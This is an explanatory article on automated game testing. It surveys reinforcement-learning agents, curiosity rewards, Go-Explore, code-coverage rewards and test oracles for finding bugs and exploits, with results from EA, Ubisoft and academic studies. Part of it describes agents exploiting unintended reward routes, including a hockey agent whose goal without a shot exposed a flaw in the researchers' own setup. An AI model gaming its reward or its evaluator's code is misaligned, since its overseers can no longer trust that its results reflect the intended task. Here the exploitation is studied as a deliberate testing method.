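# Using exploit-finding agents to test games and discover bugs

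## What does it mean to look for game exploits on purpose?

A testing agent is a program that plays a video game in order to find faults in it. Studios have long relied largely on people for this work. *Deriving and Evaluating a Detailed Taxonomy of Game Bugs* (Butt, Sherin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 189 sources on game faults, from academic papers to developers' accounts of their own projects, and found manual testing still in wide use. But some games are too large for any team of testers to cover by hand. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021), a study from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), describes games with hundreds of makers and maps measured in square kilometres. Speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible, have also hunted for the same kinds of fault for decades, both by hand and with search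 tools.

### Bugs, glitches and exploits

A bug is any behaviour of a game that its makers did not intend. Butt and colleagues sort bugs into 63 categories, and the examples here come from their catalogue. In *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, saving at the ice-cream factory corrupted the save file, and the game crashed when the player next loaded it.

A glitch is a bug that appears during play, whether or not it helps the player. In *Project Gotham Racing 3*, for example, cars started thirty feet in the air, facing the wrong way.

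An exploit is a bug or imbalance that gives the player an unintended advantage. For example, one update to the online game *Global Agenda* let players create money from nothing in the auction house. An imbalance can exist without a programming error, when every rule works as written but one tactic is far more rewarding than the designers intended.

Out of bounds means outside the area of a level, or of memory, that the developers meant to be reachable. In *Mass Effect*, an enemy's powers could throw the main character through a wall into the void around the level.

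A softlock is a state in which the game still runs but the player can no longer make progress. In *Guacamelee*, for example, players could get locked in a fight arena with no way out.

These terms overlap, since a player who slips out of bounds may find a shortcut or a softlock there. Their meanings also depend on what the developers intended, which the code does not record. According to GamesRadar+'s *One of Mario's iconic abilities was actually just a glitch*, the Nintendo designer Shigeru Miyamoto noticed an unintended behaviour in the original NES game and kept it because it was fun. The same behaviour was no longer a fault once the developers decided to keep it.

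### States, actions and reward

A state is the condition of the game at one moment, including where the player stands, what they carry, and how much time is left. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022) represents it as a fixed-length list of values, (v₀, v₁, …, vₙ). An action is an input, such as pressing the jump button. A transition is the step from one state to the next, which the game computes from the current state and the action. A reward is a number the tester assigns to an event, such as one point per goal scored.

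*Harnessing Pre-trained Generalist Agents for Software Engineering Tasks* (2023) represents all of this as one function, G: Aⁿ → (S × R)ⁿ. A is the set of possible actions, S the set of states, R the set of rewards and n the number of steps. Given n actions, the game returns n pairs of state and reward. If the game involves chance, the same actions can lead to different states on different runs, so a tester may have to repeat a sequence to see all its possible results.

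Many bugs can be described as differences between the transitions a game's makers intended and the ones the program computes. An agent encounters only the computed transitions. Imbalances are harder to describe this way, because the makers may have intended each individual transition but not the payoff from a sequence of them.

In the test levels that Bergdahl and colleagues built for a first-person game, for example, the agent receives its position relative to a goal, its speed and rotation, whether it is touching the ground, and the readings of twelve rays cast in various directions at each step. It can move, turn, sidestep and jump. It earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses the same amount for moving away, with no reward or penalty related to walls.

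Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent chooses an action in each state using a rule called a policy, which is close to random at first. As the agent plays, the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This process repeats many times, and the agents in the EA test levels needed between 50 million and a billion frames (steps of the game's clock). Early in training they spread out evenly over the map, but by the end they kept to a near-optimal path. To keep them exploring, a tester can add a curiosity reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen or cannot yet predict.

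Search doesn't need a trained policy. A search program tries sequences of actions, records where they lead, and uses the record to decide what to try next. It can't try every sequence except in tiny games, because ten possible inputs per frame at sixty frames a second allow 10⁶⁰ sequences in a single second of play. Practical methods therefore have to be selective. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) steers the agent with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next trial. The paper argues against RL because the resource-intensive training has to start again whenever the levels change in an important way. Bergdahl and colleagues view retraining more favorably, since the setup hardly changes, whereas a hand-written test script may need rewriting after every update. Training can also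 be quick for a small task. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score in a hockey game on one PC, and each run of ordinary RL took between 16 minutes and about two and a half hours.

### Why a tester wants the unwanted behaviour

RL agents often collect reward in ways their designers did not intend. This is a problem in most applications, but testers want it to happen because each unintended route to the reward points to a flaw.

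Bergdahl and colleagues show the effect with a wall that has no collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. A scripted agent followed a navigation mesh, a ready-made map of where characters can walk, and went around the wall every time. The RL agent soon learned to walk straight through it. The navigation mesh reflects how the makers expected characters to move through the level, so an agent that follows it won't find routes they didn't anticipate. The RL agent started with no information about how people are supposed to play, which the EA researchers argue is an advantage for finding exploits. This exploit was easy to find, though, because the missing mesh opened a shortcut to the goal and the reward led the agent to it. The agent would have received no reward for finding a hole in a wall with nothing useful behind it.

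The hockey study applies the same idea to a commercial game, a development version of EA's *NHL 26*. Human testers had been looking for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie, and had to repeat the work after changes to the game. Fuchs and colleagues put an RL agent in control of a lone forward and rewarded it for every goal, with smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and for taking promising shots. They gave it the controls a human player has, let it act only on every fifth frame and smoothed its stick movements, so that a person could copy what it found. Six of the resulting strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an old version of the game in which those exploits still worked, so the agents could rediscover them.

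The agent also surprised the researchers by scoring without taking a shot, which at first caused a bug in their experimental setup. When an agent finds an unintended route, the flaw can be in the tester's reward or code as easily as in the game, so someone has to check where it is.

### Reaching a fault and recognising it

In *World of Bugs*, Wilkins and Stathis (2022) divide a testing agent's job into exploration, or playing the game to encounter bugs, and identification, or determining whether a situation contains one. Their research platform includes a level where an agent can get stuck at the bottom of a lift shaft, but only after a particular sequence of actions. To find this bug, the agent has to perform that sequence, and then something has to recognize that the agent is stuck because of a fault in the game and not because it is playing badly.

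Sometimes it is easy to tell that a behaviour is a bug. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022) gives the example of a map hole, where the player falls through the ground. Checking the player's height at every step could catch it. Other faults are harder to recognise. Butt and colleagues describe a card in *Paper Mario: The Origami King* that opens a secret stage and disappears on use. A player who leaves the stage before finishing its quest can never get the card back. Leaving a stage is an ordinary action, and the fault lies in what it makes impossible afterwards. A test oracle is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is correct or a bug, and it can be a line of code, a model or a person. In the hockey study, the oracle was a human expert, who had to review the candidates the agents produced.

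*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, treats playing well and testing well as different abilities. An agent might finish a quest without reporting a villager floating beside the road. Another agent might be good at recognizing bugs but never get far enough to see the villager. Some tools avoid having to play through the game by loading it directly into the state to be inspected, but a tester still has to establish that ordinary play can reach that state.

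For a single bug, the two halves multiply:

P(found) = P(reached) × P(recognised, given that it was reached)

An agent that reaches 80% of the bugs in a game and recognises 80% of those will report only 64% of all the bugs. Most published scores give only this combined rate. Maniar and Banatt (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, planted 48 bugs in a role-playing game made for research and had language models play it. The planted bugs included softlocks that a player could cause by destroying an item needed for a quest. The two best models each reported 31 of the 48, or about 65%. The score does not show how many of the 17 bugs each model missed it never encountered, and how many it encountered but did not report.

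### Speedrunners, and why games suit the question

Speedrunning is the human practice closest to this work. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible under a set of rules, called a category. The category determines which exploits are allowed, and in many categories a run depends on glitches that skip parts of the game. Speedrunners therefore search for flaws with a clear measure to improve, their time, although they want to use the flaws they find, while a studio usually wants to remove them. In a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), the maker builds the run as a file of inputs, frame by frame, typically in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. The maker can save the whole state of the machine in a savestate, try something, and go back if it fails. This process is a search in the sense described above, with a person choosing the next trial.

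Looking for exploits can bring speedrunners very close to the fastest time thought possible. On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds. *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026) reports that this is 33 milliseconds, or two frames, slower than what tool-assisted runs suggest is a perfect time. That time is perfect only for the tricks people know about, and a new glitch could make a faster one possible.

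Games are a good place to study this kind of search because failed attempts have almost no consequences. A tester can repeatedly reset a game to the same starting point and run many copies at once. With five machines, Bergdahl and colleagues reached about 30,000 actions a second, which they equate to 3,000 human players each taking ten actions a second. Testers can also plant bugs and count how many an agent reports. Some games also have a long record of human effort to compare against. Players have been looking for flaws in *Super Mario Bros.* since it appeared in 1985, and few other pieces of software have had so many people do this for fun.

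Here, an optimizer is anything that keeps changing its behaviour to raise a score, such as an RL agent, a search program or a community of speedrunners. It is well established that optimizers find some flaws, but much less clear that they will find any particular one. When Fuchs and colleagues ran ordinary RL on the hockey game twenty times from different random starts, all twenty agents ended up with one of the same two scoring tricks, although other effective tricks existed. A studio relying on those runs would have had to fix those two tricks and train again before it was likely to find the others.

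## How does an agent search a game for states nobody intended?

The unintended states an agent reaches depend mostly on what it is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for reaching a goal finds flaws that help it get there, while an agent rewarded for novelty goes wherever it hasn't been and can run into flaws that are useless to players. Much of the research since 2020 has been about how to reward novelty without the agent getting lost in a large game.

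### Rewarding progress towards a goal

Bergdahl and colleagues at EA built four small test levels. One had the wall without a collision mesh that the RL agent learned to walk through. Another had the same layout plus five areas where a player gets stuck. The other two were climbing and jumping courses, one with moving platforms. They used the same observations, settings and reward in all four levels, and started the agents from the same positions every time so that the agents had to reach new areas themselves rather than being placed there at random.

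They trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which tended to score higher than the other algorithms they tried. PPO plays a batch of the game and estimates, for each action taken, how much better or worse it turned out than the agent's average from that state. This estimate is called the advantage, A. If ρ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

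min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" keeps ρ inside the stated range and ε is usually 0.2. When an action has turned out well, the policy gains nothing from raising its probability by more than 20% in one round. An odd move that works, like walking into a wall, therefore becomes a habit gradually, which is one reason training takes so many frames. The agents needed about 88 million frames to reach 80% of the maximum reward in the level with the missing collision mesh, and 342 million on the course with moving platforms.

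The reward also affects which flaws an agent keeps exploiting after training. RL algorithms normally discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, with γ a little below one. Suppose a goal lies ten metres away on the far side of a wall, the agent moves one metre per step, each metre gained or lost is worth one point, and γ is 0.99. Walking straight through a hole in the wall earns about 9.6 points. If the proper route leads ten metres away from the goal and then twenty metres back towards it, the points add up to ten before discounting but only about 6.9 after it. If a wall on the opposite side of the map also has a hole, walking ten metres away from the goal through that hole and then back earns about −0.9. An agent might go through it by chance early in training, but it will learn not to do so again.

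Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022) argue in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* that the EA design's reward for preset goals biases the agent against exploring the rest of the game. Fuchs and colleagues accept this bias on purpose in their hockey study. They only wanted exploits that help a player score, so they contrast their work with research that maximises coverage.

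Still, agents trained with the goal reward in the EA study did find some faults that earned them no reward. In the level with the five sticking areas, the researchers plotted where each agent was when its time ran out, and all five areas showed up clearly on the map. The agents found these areas by accident, probably mostly early in training, when they were still spread over the whole level. Accidental discovery works when a level is small and easy to wander around. On the course with moving platforms, agents could reach one goal only by jumping along two thin ledges, and they managed this only at the end of training. Few agents would have reached a sticking area beyond those ledges.

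### Rewarding novelty

The usual remedy is to add a curiosity reward. In its simplest form, the program keeps a count N(s) of how often the agent has visited each state s, and pays a bonus of

r(s) = β / √N(s)

where β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit to a state earns β, the fourth earns half of that, and the hundredth earns 0.1β. A hundred visits to one state earn about 18.6β in total, while a hundred different new states earn 100β, so the agent does better by moving on. Some versions pay 1/N(s) instead, which falls faster: the hundredth visit is worth only a hundredth of the first.

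Counting visits only works if the agent returns to the same state, which almost never happens in a 3D game if the program records exact positions. The program has to divide the map into cells and count visits to each cell instead. A map of 500 by 500 metres and 60 metres high contains 15 million one-metre cubes.

In 2021, Gordillo and colleagues at EA used a count-based bonus to get agents to explore a 3D map 500 metres square. According to Lu and colleagues, the EA team also rewarded the agents for reaching the corners of the map and used the visit counts to decide where to restart them, and the method covered the map. Several agents learned in parallel, and the team combined their exploration data. Luo and colleagues report that this raised coverage in a setting where earlier exploration techniques had performed poorly. But in *CCPT*, a later EA study, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022)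 object that the approach leaves designers to work out where the faults are and how the agents found them.

Another form of curiosity reward replaces the count with a prediction error. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers, f(s). The second network learns to predict that list, f̂(s), from the states the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared error:

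r(s) = ‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖²

For example, if the fixed network outputs (0.3, 0.8) for a new room and the predictor outputs (0.1, 0.4), the bonus is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. After many visits, the predictor's output might be (0.28, 0.77), and the bonus drops to 0.0013. This method needs no table of cells, and what the predictor learns about one state carries over to similar ones. However, training the predictor on one part of the map can erase what it learned about another, so the bonus is not a reliable record of where the agent has been.

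### Exploring near a human route

A pure curiosity reward spreads the agent's effort over the whole map, including parts that the designers don't need tested that day. Sestini and colleagues kept the agent close to routes that people had demonstrated. They call the method curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories (CCPT), and its reward is

R = α·r_c + (1 − α)·r_i + r_e

Here r_c is an RND bonus, r_i rewards the agent for moving as the human demonstrators did, and r_e is ten points for every step in the goal area. A separate network, trained to tell the agent's moves from the humans', supplies r_i. At the start of each episode, the program draws α at random between 0 and 1 and gives it to the agent as part of its input. This lets one agent learn a range of behaviour, from copying the demonstration (α near 0) to reaching the same goal in a very different way (α near 1).

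The researchers tested this on a map about 500 metres square with lifts, moving platforms and climbable surfaces, where they had planted faults such as missing collision boxes. They chose the four goal areas that were hardest to reach and recorded six demonstrations for each. After training, the program took the exploratory runs that had reached a goal, averaged the curiosity bonus along each one, and flagged those with a high average, since they had strayed far from the intended route. The comparison with simpler rewards came out like this:

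| Reward | States explored (millions) | Bugs reached | Bugs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity and imitation in fixed proportion | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

The curiosity-only agents explored 25% more states than the CCPT agents but reached three fewer bugs. The CCPT agents reached more partly because demonstrations showed them how to get to the areas under test. The numbers are small, but they suggest that where an agent explores matters as well as how much. In one case the agent found a glitch that let it jump endlessly in mid-air and used it to get over a wall. Sestini and colleagues point out that it had learned to exploit the glitch and wasn't just triggering it at random.

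CCPT needs a separate experiment for each area, and it can miss bugs that are far from any demonstration. Other methods balance progress and novelty differently. Wuji, which was tested on commercial combat games, combines RL with evolutionary search. Luo and colleagues describe the Alternative Path Finder, which learns the paths that testers have already covered and adjusts the reward to encourage different ones.

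### Returning to a stored state

All of these agents have to play back to the edge of the explored area before they can explore further. Suppose a route crosses five ledges, and random button presses get the agent from one ledge to the next once in twenty attempts. The chance of crossing all five in a row is one in 3.2 million. If the program saves the game at each new ledge and restarts from there, the agent needs about twenty attempts per ledge, or a hundred in total.

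Go-Explore, an algorithm first developed for hard Atari games, relies on this. Lu and colleagues adapted it to reachability testing, which means finding out which parts of a map a player can get to. Their version works as follows:

1. The agent takes random actions from its current position.
2. If it is more than a metre from every position stored so far, the program stores the new one.
3. After 128 steps, the program picks a stored position and restarts the agent there.
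4. The choice favours positions with few visits, or positions close to a part of the navigation mesh that no agent has reached yet.

The program records only the positions that agents reach and uses no neural network. It then compares these positions with the navigation mesh. A position far from the mesh is suspicious because the developers didn't expect characters to be there. A part of the mesh that no agent reached is also suspicious, since something may be blocking the way.

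The researchers ran sixteen agents at once, sharing one list, on three levels built in Unreal Engine 5. The smallest level was about 100 metres square and had two planted bugs: a badly configured point that let agents reach the top of the boundary wall and fall off the map, and a misplaced volume that let them walk into a solid block. Go-Explore consistently found both in runs of about half an hour. It also covered the largest level, a city 1.5 kilometres square, in ten hours on one machine and found several places where an agent could escape the intended area. Agents trained with RND made little progress on the large levels.

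Lu and colleagues then gave the RND agents the same restarts, to see whether the restarts alone made the difference. These agents explored faster than the random ones at first but ended up covering less of the map. The paper suggests that RND may have kept preferring areas where it had earned reward before. The method of choosing restart positions also mattered. On the city map, aiming for unreached parts of the navigation mesh covered the mesh fastest but found far fewer distinct positions than favouring rarely visited places. That is a drawback for a tester, because out-of-bounds positions are by definition off the mesh.

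The method depends on saving and restoring the game at will, which a studio can usually arrange for its own game. It is also limited by its use of random actions. These are good enough for walking, jumping and falling off things, but they are unlikely to complete a dozen quest steps in the right order unless the program saves progress through the quest as well as across the map.

### Doors, buttons and a second observer

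In many games, an agent can reach some places only by doing things in the right order. *Towards Agent-Based Testing of 3D Games using Reinforcement Learning* (Ferdous, Kifetew et al., 2022) uses an open-source maze game called *Lab Recruits*, in which buttons open and close doors. In one level, the agent presses a button to open the first door and finds a second button behind it. The second button opens two more doors but closes the first. The agent has to leave through one of the newly opened doors and press a third button to reopen the first door before it can get to the final room. Where an agent can go therefore depends on which buttons it has pressed as well as where it is standing.

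For this reason the researchers defined a state by the doors and buttons the agent can see and whether each is open or pressed. The curiosity reward depends on how much the current state differs from the most similar one in memory. They measure similarity with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. Suppose the agent sees two unpressed buttons and two closed doors. It presses one button, and a door opens to reveal another closed door and another unpressed button. The first state has four items and the second has six. They share only the button and the door that didn't change, so there are eight distinct items and the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25. This low similarity earns a high reward, while walking back into a familiar room earns a low and declining one.

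A single agent has trouble learning in this game because it often can't see what pressing a button did. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) adds a second agent that never acts. It reports what is visible from its position, and the active agent combines this with its own view. The researchers compared this system, cMarlTest, with the earlier single agent, running each ten times on every level. Besides the area explored, they measured the share of possible door and button states the agents observed and the share of button-to-door connections the agents exercised.

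On medium-sized levels, cMarlTest observed more than 70% of the door and button states and exercised more than half of the connections. The single agent stayed below 60% of the states and 50% of the connections. The pair was also faster on most levels, apparently because the single agent got stuck in one part of the maze. On large levels, coverage peaked at around 55%, even with more actions allowed per episode. Ferdous and colleagues measured only coverage and left detecting faulty behaviour to future work.

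### Aiming at the code

The methods so far look for new places or new arrangements of objects, but bugs are in the code or the data it reads, and reaching a new place does not always run new code. *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (Mu, Yoda and colleagues, 2025) describes SMART, a system for testing game updates, where the tester knows which lines of code have changed. SMART compares the old and new versions and lists every changed line and branch (one outcome of a condition such as an "if" statement). A language model reads the changes and breaks each new quest into ordered subgoals. For an onion pizza in a cooking game, these include preparing the dough, assembling the pizza and baking it. The model also writes a reward rule for each subgoal and helps work out which changed code is relevant at each stage.

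An RL agent then plays the quest. In every episode, it gets a reward for each subgoal it completes in order. It also gets a bonus for running a changed line or branch of code, but only the first time that code runs during training. Once the agent has learned to make the pizza, the normal route still gives the subgoal rewards but no longer gives any code bonus. To earn more, the agent has to vary what it does, for instance by trying another kitchen tool before chopping the tomato.

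Mu and colleagues tried this on 21 new quests in a version of *Overcooked* and 20 in *Minecraft*. In *Overcooked*, SMART ran 98% of the changed branches. An agent with a curiosity reward visited more distinct states (about 27,100 against 23,700) but ran only 55% of the changed branches, slightly fewer than an agent without the reward. In *Minecraft*, SMART ran 94% and the curiosity agent 51%. The researchers conclude that exploring new states is different from exploring new code.

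The curiosity agent that SMART was compared with may have been a weak baseline, though. Its bonus was 0.01/√N(s), while every step in the game carried a 0.1-point penalty, so the penalty outweighed the bonus even in a brand-new state. SMART also had the advantage of being rewarded for exactly what the score measured. The partial versions of SMART are more informative. With the code bonus but no subgoals, the agent completed only 5% of quests and ran 28% of the changed branches, which is worse than random play, because it didn't get far enough into the quests to reach most of the code. With subgoals but no code bonus, it completed 96% of quests but ran only 61% of the branches, because it kept to the standard route.

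Some of the code that SMART missed handles misuse, such as stacking ingredients in an illegal order or leaving a pizza alone for too long. An agent that follows sensible subgoals rarely does these things. Mu and colleagues suggest adding fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or mutated inputs, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach a given line of code.

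Adaikkappan, Martineau and colleagues (2026), from McGill University and the publisher Ubisoft, point out in *CA2* that the same game state can trigger different functions depending on the agent's action, so visiting every state would not guarantee running all the code. Their agent receives a target function and, at each step, a record of the functions that its last action triggered. In the survival game *Crafter*, it reached its target in 56% of attempts, against 49% for the same agent without the record. In a simpler robot game, the figures were 47% and 41%. The agent learned entirely from recordings of human testers, so it is better suited to rechecking known functions after an update than to finding ones that nobody has triggered.

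### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Most of this research maximises coverage in the hope of finding bugs. Ferdous and colleagues (2022) describe the underlying assumption that good exploration means higher coverage and therefore a better chance of finding anomalies. An agent has to reach a bug to find it, but that doesn't establish that a higher coverage score predicts more bugs. Researchers have studied that relationship far more in ordinary software than in games.

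Studies disagree on how well code coverage predicts fault detection. *Silent Success* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems. Larger suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults, but once the researchers controlled for size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports that Kochhar and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of post-release bugs in 100 open-source Java projects, and that Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rises significantly only when coverage is already high. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) compared tests written by different language models and found a moderate to strong correlation between coverage and the detection of real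 bugs, but that analysis did not account for the number of tests. A studio comparing two testing agents should therefore give them equal playing time before drawing strong conclusions from their coverage.

Games also make it hard to decide what to cover. Many of the studies count the positions an agent reaches, but position is only a small part of a game's state. The map with 15 million one-metre cells has 150 million combinations of position and speed if the tester distinguishes ten ranges of speed, and about 157 trillion combinations if the player can also carry any selection of twenty different items. A single kilobyte of the game's memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² different states. An agent could visit every cell on the map and still have seen almost none of the game's possible states.

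A search that tracks only the player's position can miss bugs that depend on other parts of the game's state. In *Paper Mario: The Origami King*, a player who has used up the card for the secret stage can stand in all the same places as a player who still has it, so a map of visited positions would look the same for both. The version of Go-Explore that Lu and colleagues used has this limitation. It stores a position only if no stored position is within a metre, so if one agent walks across a platform and another later crosses it at an unusual speed, the program won't save the second crossing as a place to restart from. The search can then find a glitch that depends on arriving fast, or with a particular item, only if the glitch happens within the next few random steps after arriving.

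If the program counts every variable, practically every state is new, so the bonus hardly ever falls and the agent gets no guidance about where to go. The tester has to choose which variables to count, as Ferdous and colleagues did with doors and buttons, and that choice reflects what the tester already suspects. An agent can also do well on one measure of coverage and poorly on another. *Scenario-Driven Neuroevolution* (2026) describes training neural networks to play 13 games by evolution, guided either by the code they ran or by a simple model of what a player should achieve. Average branch coverage was similar, at 85% and 80% respectively. But in a game called *Dragons*, the agent guided by the model covered the whole model while running only a small fraction of the code's branches.

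Counting the positions an agent visits is reasonable when faults are fixed to a place. *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA* (2026) looks for clipping, where one object passes through another. One component steers a character through all the reachable areas of a level, and a separate vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) inspects the collected images for faults. Separating exploration from inspection addresses a common complaint about exploring agents. According to *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), testers based on RL or search need training for each game and access to its internal state, and they do not describe what is wrong with the states they reach.

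## How can a program tell that what it found is a bug?

When the agent in the EA test level walked through the wall with no collision mesh, the game moved it forward as it would on open ground. The game was following its own rules, and a log of the run would show a series of ordinary positions. *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) defines a test case as an input together with a precise description of the correct output. Exploring agents produce huge numbers of inputs, but somebody or something else has to describe the correct outputs. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Of the 78 academic studies on game testing that Butt and colleagues reviewed, 20 did not clearly explain how they detected bugs.

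*Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues, 2022) lists five categories of bug that published oracles check for: crash (the game stops working), stuck (the agent can't win), balance (the game is too easy or too hard), logical (the game reaches an invalid state) and user experience (faults in graphics or sound). The simplest oracles check for crashes and stuck states, and require almost no information about the game.

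### Crashes, freezes and slow frames

A program can detect a crash by checking whether the game is still running. This check works on any game and rarely gives a false alarm, although a fault in the test machine can also crash a game. But it misses bugs that leave the game running. Luo and colleagues cite a study of bug reports at the Chinese publisher NetEase, which found that graphical glitches were frequent and that crash-only testing missed them.

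Programs usually detect a stuck game with a timer, reporting a fault if the state hasn't changed for, say, a minute. ICARUS, which Pfau, Smeddinck and Malaka (2017) describe in *Automated game testing with icarus*, plays adventure games made with one engine. The studio Daedalic Entertainment, where it was developed, used it to check daily builds. It finishes a game in about the time a professional tester needs for a speedrun. According to Tufano and colleagues, ICARUS detects crashes and stuck states by itself but needs some human help with user-experience bugs.

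A timer gives false alarms during long loading screens and cutscenes, or when an agent keeps pushing at a door it hasn't learned to open. It also misses many softlocks. A player locked in the *Guacamelee* fight arena can still run and jump, so the state keeps changing. Proving that this is a softlock means showing that no sequence of actions leads out, which is practical only in small games. In a large game, a program can only report that many attempts to escape from the same savestate have failed.

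Tufano and colleagues used a time limit of another kind to find places where a game slows down. They had a trained agent drive round a track in the kart-racing game *SuperTuxKart* 300 times and measured how long the game took to draw each group of four frames. They set the limit at 18.36 milliseconds, which was five standard deviations above the average plus an allowance for the extra load during training. A place counted as slow if the drawing time exceeded the limit on more than half of an agent's visits. An agent rewarded for finding slow places found 173, while an agent trained only to drive found 33.

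However, 18.36 milliseconds for four frames is 218 frames a second, which is more than players need. The researchers used powerful hardware and the lowest graphics settings. Their oracle found places that were unusually slow for that game on that machine, and a developer would still have to decide whether they were too slow for players.

### Rules written by developers

An invariant is a condition that should hold in every state of the game. For a character with health h and maximum health H, one invariant is

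0 ≤ h ≤ H

Suppose a program checks the invariant that a character's health, h, never exceeds its maximum, H, which is 100. A character with 90 health drinks a potion that should restore 25, up to the maximum. If the programmer forgot the cap, health rises to 115, the check fails immediately, and the tester knows which action caused it. But if the potion restores only 5 by mistake, health rises to 95 and the invariant still holds. To catch that bug, the developer needs a stricter rule for the potion, h′ = min(h + 25, H), where h′ is health after drinking, and a similar rule for every other item. Even the simple rule can give false alarms. If a character takes off armour that was adding 20 to the maximum, health may exceed the new maximum for a frame until the game recalculates health.

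*Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* notes that checking exactly whether the player is inside the level is difficult, though possible, when the level has an irregular shape that changes over time. This check also wouldn't catch the missing collision mesh, because both sides of that wall are inside the level. A better rule for that bug is that a character's path from one frame to the next must not cross a visible wall. The program would need a list of walls that doesn't come from the collision data, and it would give false alarms at waterfalls and secret passages that players are meant to walk through.

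Some rules are about the order of events. Van Schie's student thesis, *Using Intelligent Agent for Automated Testing of Computer Games*, monitored the dungeon game *NetHack* with linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The monitor could detect invalid transitions automatically, but the agent playing the game wasn't good enough to test it effectively. For the card that players can lose in *Paper Mario: The Origami King*, a suitable rule might be that a player who leaves the secret stage with its quest unfinished eventually gets the card back. No finite playthrough can show that this rule is broken, because the card might still turn up later. The tester has to set a deadline or prove from the code whether the rule holds.

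Developers can also write down more of the design. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Humanlike Agents* (Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer, 2019) requires them to supply a set of design constraints and a graph of the game's scenario. The tool replays the agents' actions and reports where the game departs from the constraints or the graph, but it doesn't check for visual glitches. *Enhancing Automated Video Game Regression Testing through Behavior-Driven Development and Imitation Learning* (Mastain and Petrillo, 2026) defines the expected behaviour in ordinary language. In both approaches a person has to think of each rule, so written rules are good at finding familiar kinds of fault in unexpected places but much worse at finding kinds that nobody has thought of.

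### Comparing two versions of a game

After an update, a program can use the previous version of the game as a reference. Eidos-Montréal's *Automated Game Testing* describes how much of a tester's time goes into checking that existing mechanics still work after each change. *Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem at NetEase, where the game *Justice* went through three internal versions and more than 400 code changes a day.

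In one method, an RL agent plays the new version of a game, and the program then replays its actions in the old version. The replay stops when the two states differ or the old version doesn't allow an action, and the agent continues playing the old version from that point. The agent earns reward for completing the task, for reaching states it has rarely visited, and for actions that lead up to a difference between the versions.

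The researchers tried this on one task with seven known regression bugs (bugs introduced by an update), giving each strategy 50,000 steps. A random agent visited the most states but found few differences. Agents rewarded for variety found more differences and more bugs. The test was preliminary, and one task with seven bugs is too little to show how well the method works elsewhere.

Developers often intend the differences between versions, so Wu and colleagues used differences only to guide the agent. To decide what was a bug, they checked mainly for crashes and stuck states. Detecting a logical error that leaves the game running would require another oracle, or a person to look through the differences. A bug that exists in both versions produces no difference.

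Chance also causes false alarms. *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (Kato, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) identifies physics, random events and the decisions of computer-controlled characters as sources of randomness in open-world games. A tester can give both versions of the game the same sequence of random numbers, but if an update uses one extra number, every later event gets a different number. Incomplete exploration causes false alarms too. Some states that Wu and colleagues had counted as unique to one version later turned up in the other.

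### Comparing two related runs

Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same program, without needing to know the right answer for either. *Gimitest* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation for a program P and inputs x and y as

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs are related in a certain way, the outputs must also be related in a certain way. Suppose a character in the middle of a symmetrical room jumps right in one run and left in another. If it lands 3.2 metres away on the right but 3.4 metres away on the left, something is probably wrong, even if the tester doesn't know how far a jump should go. But the test misses the bug if the character lands 3.4 metres away on both sides when the designers wanted 3.2.

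This kind of test can also catch some exploits. For example, a run in which the player buys an item and immediately sells it back should not end with more money than a run in which they do nothing. A violation could reveal a way to create money from nothing, or it might be a false alarm if the price changed between the two trades.

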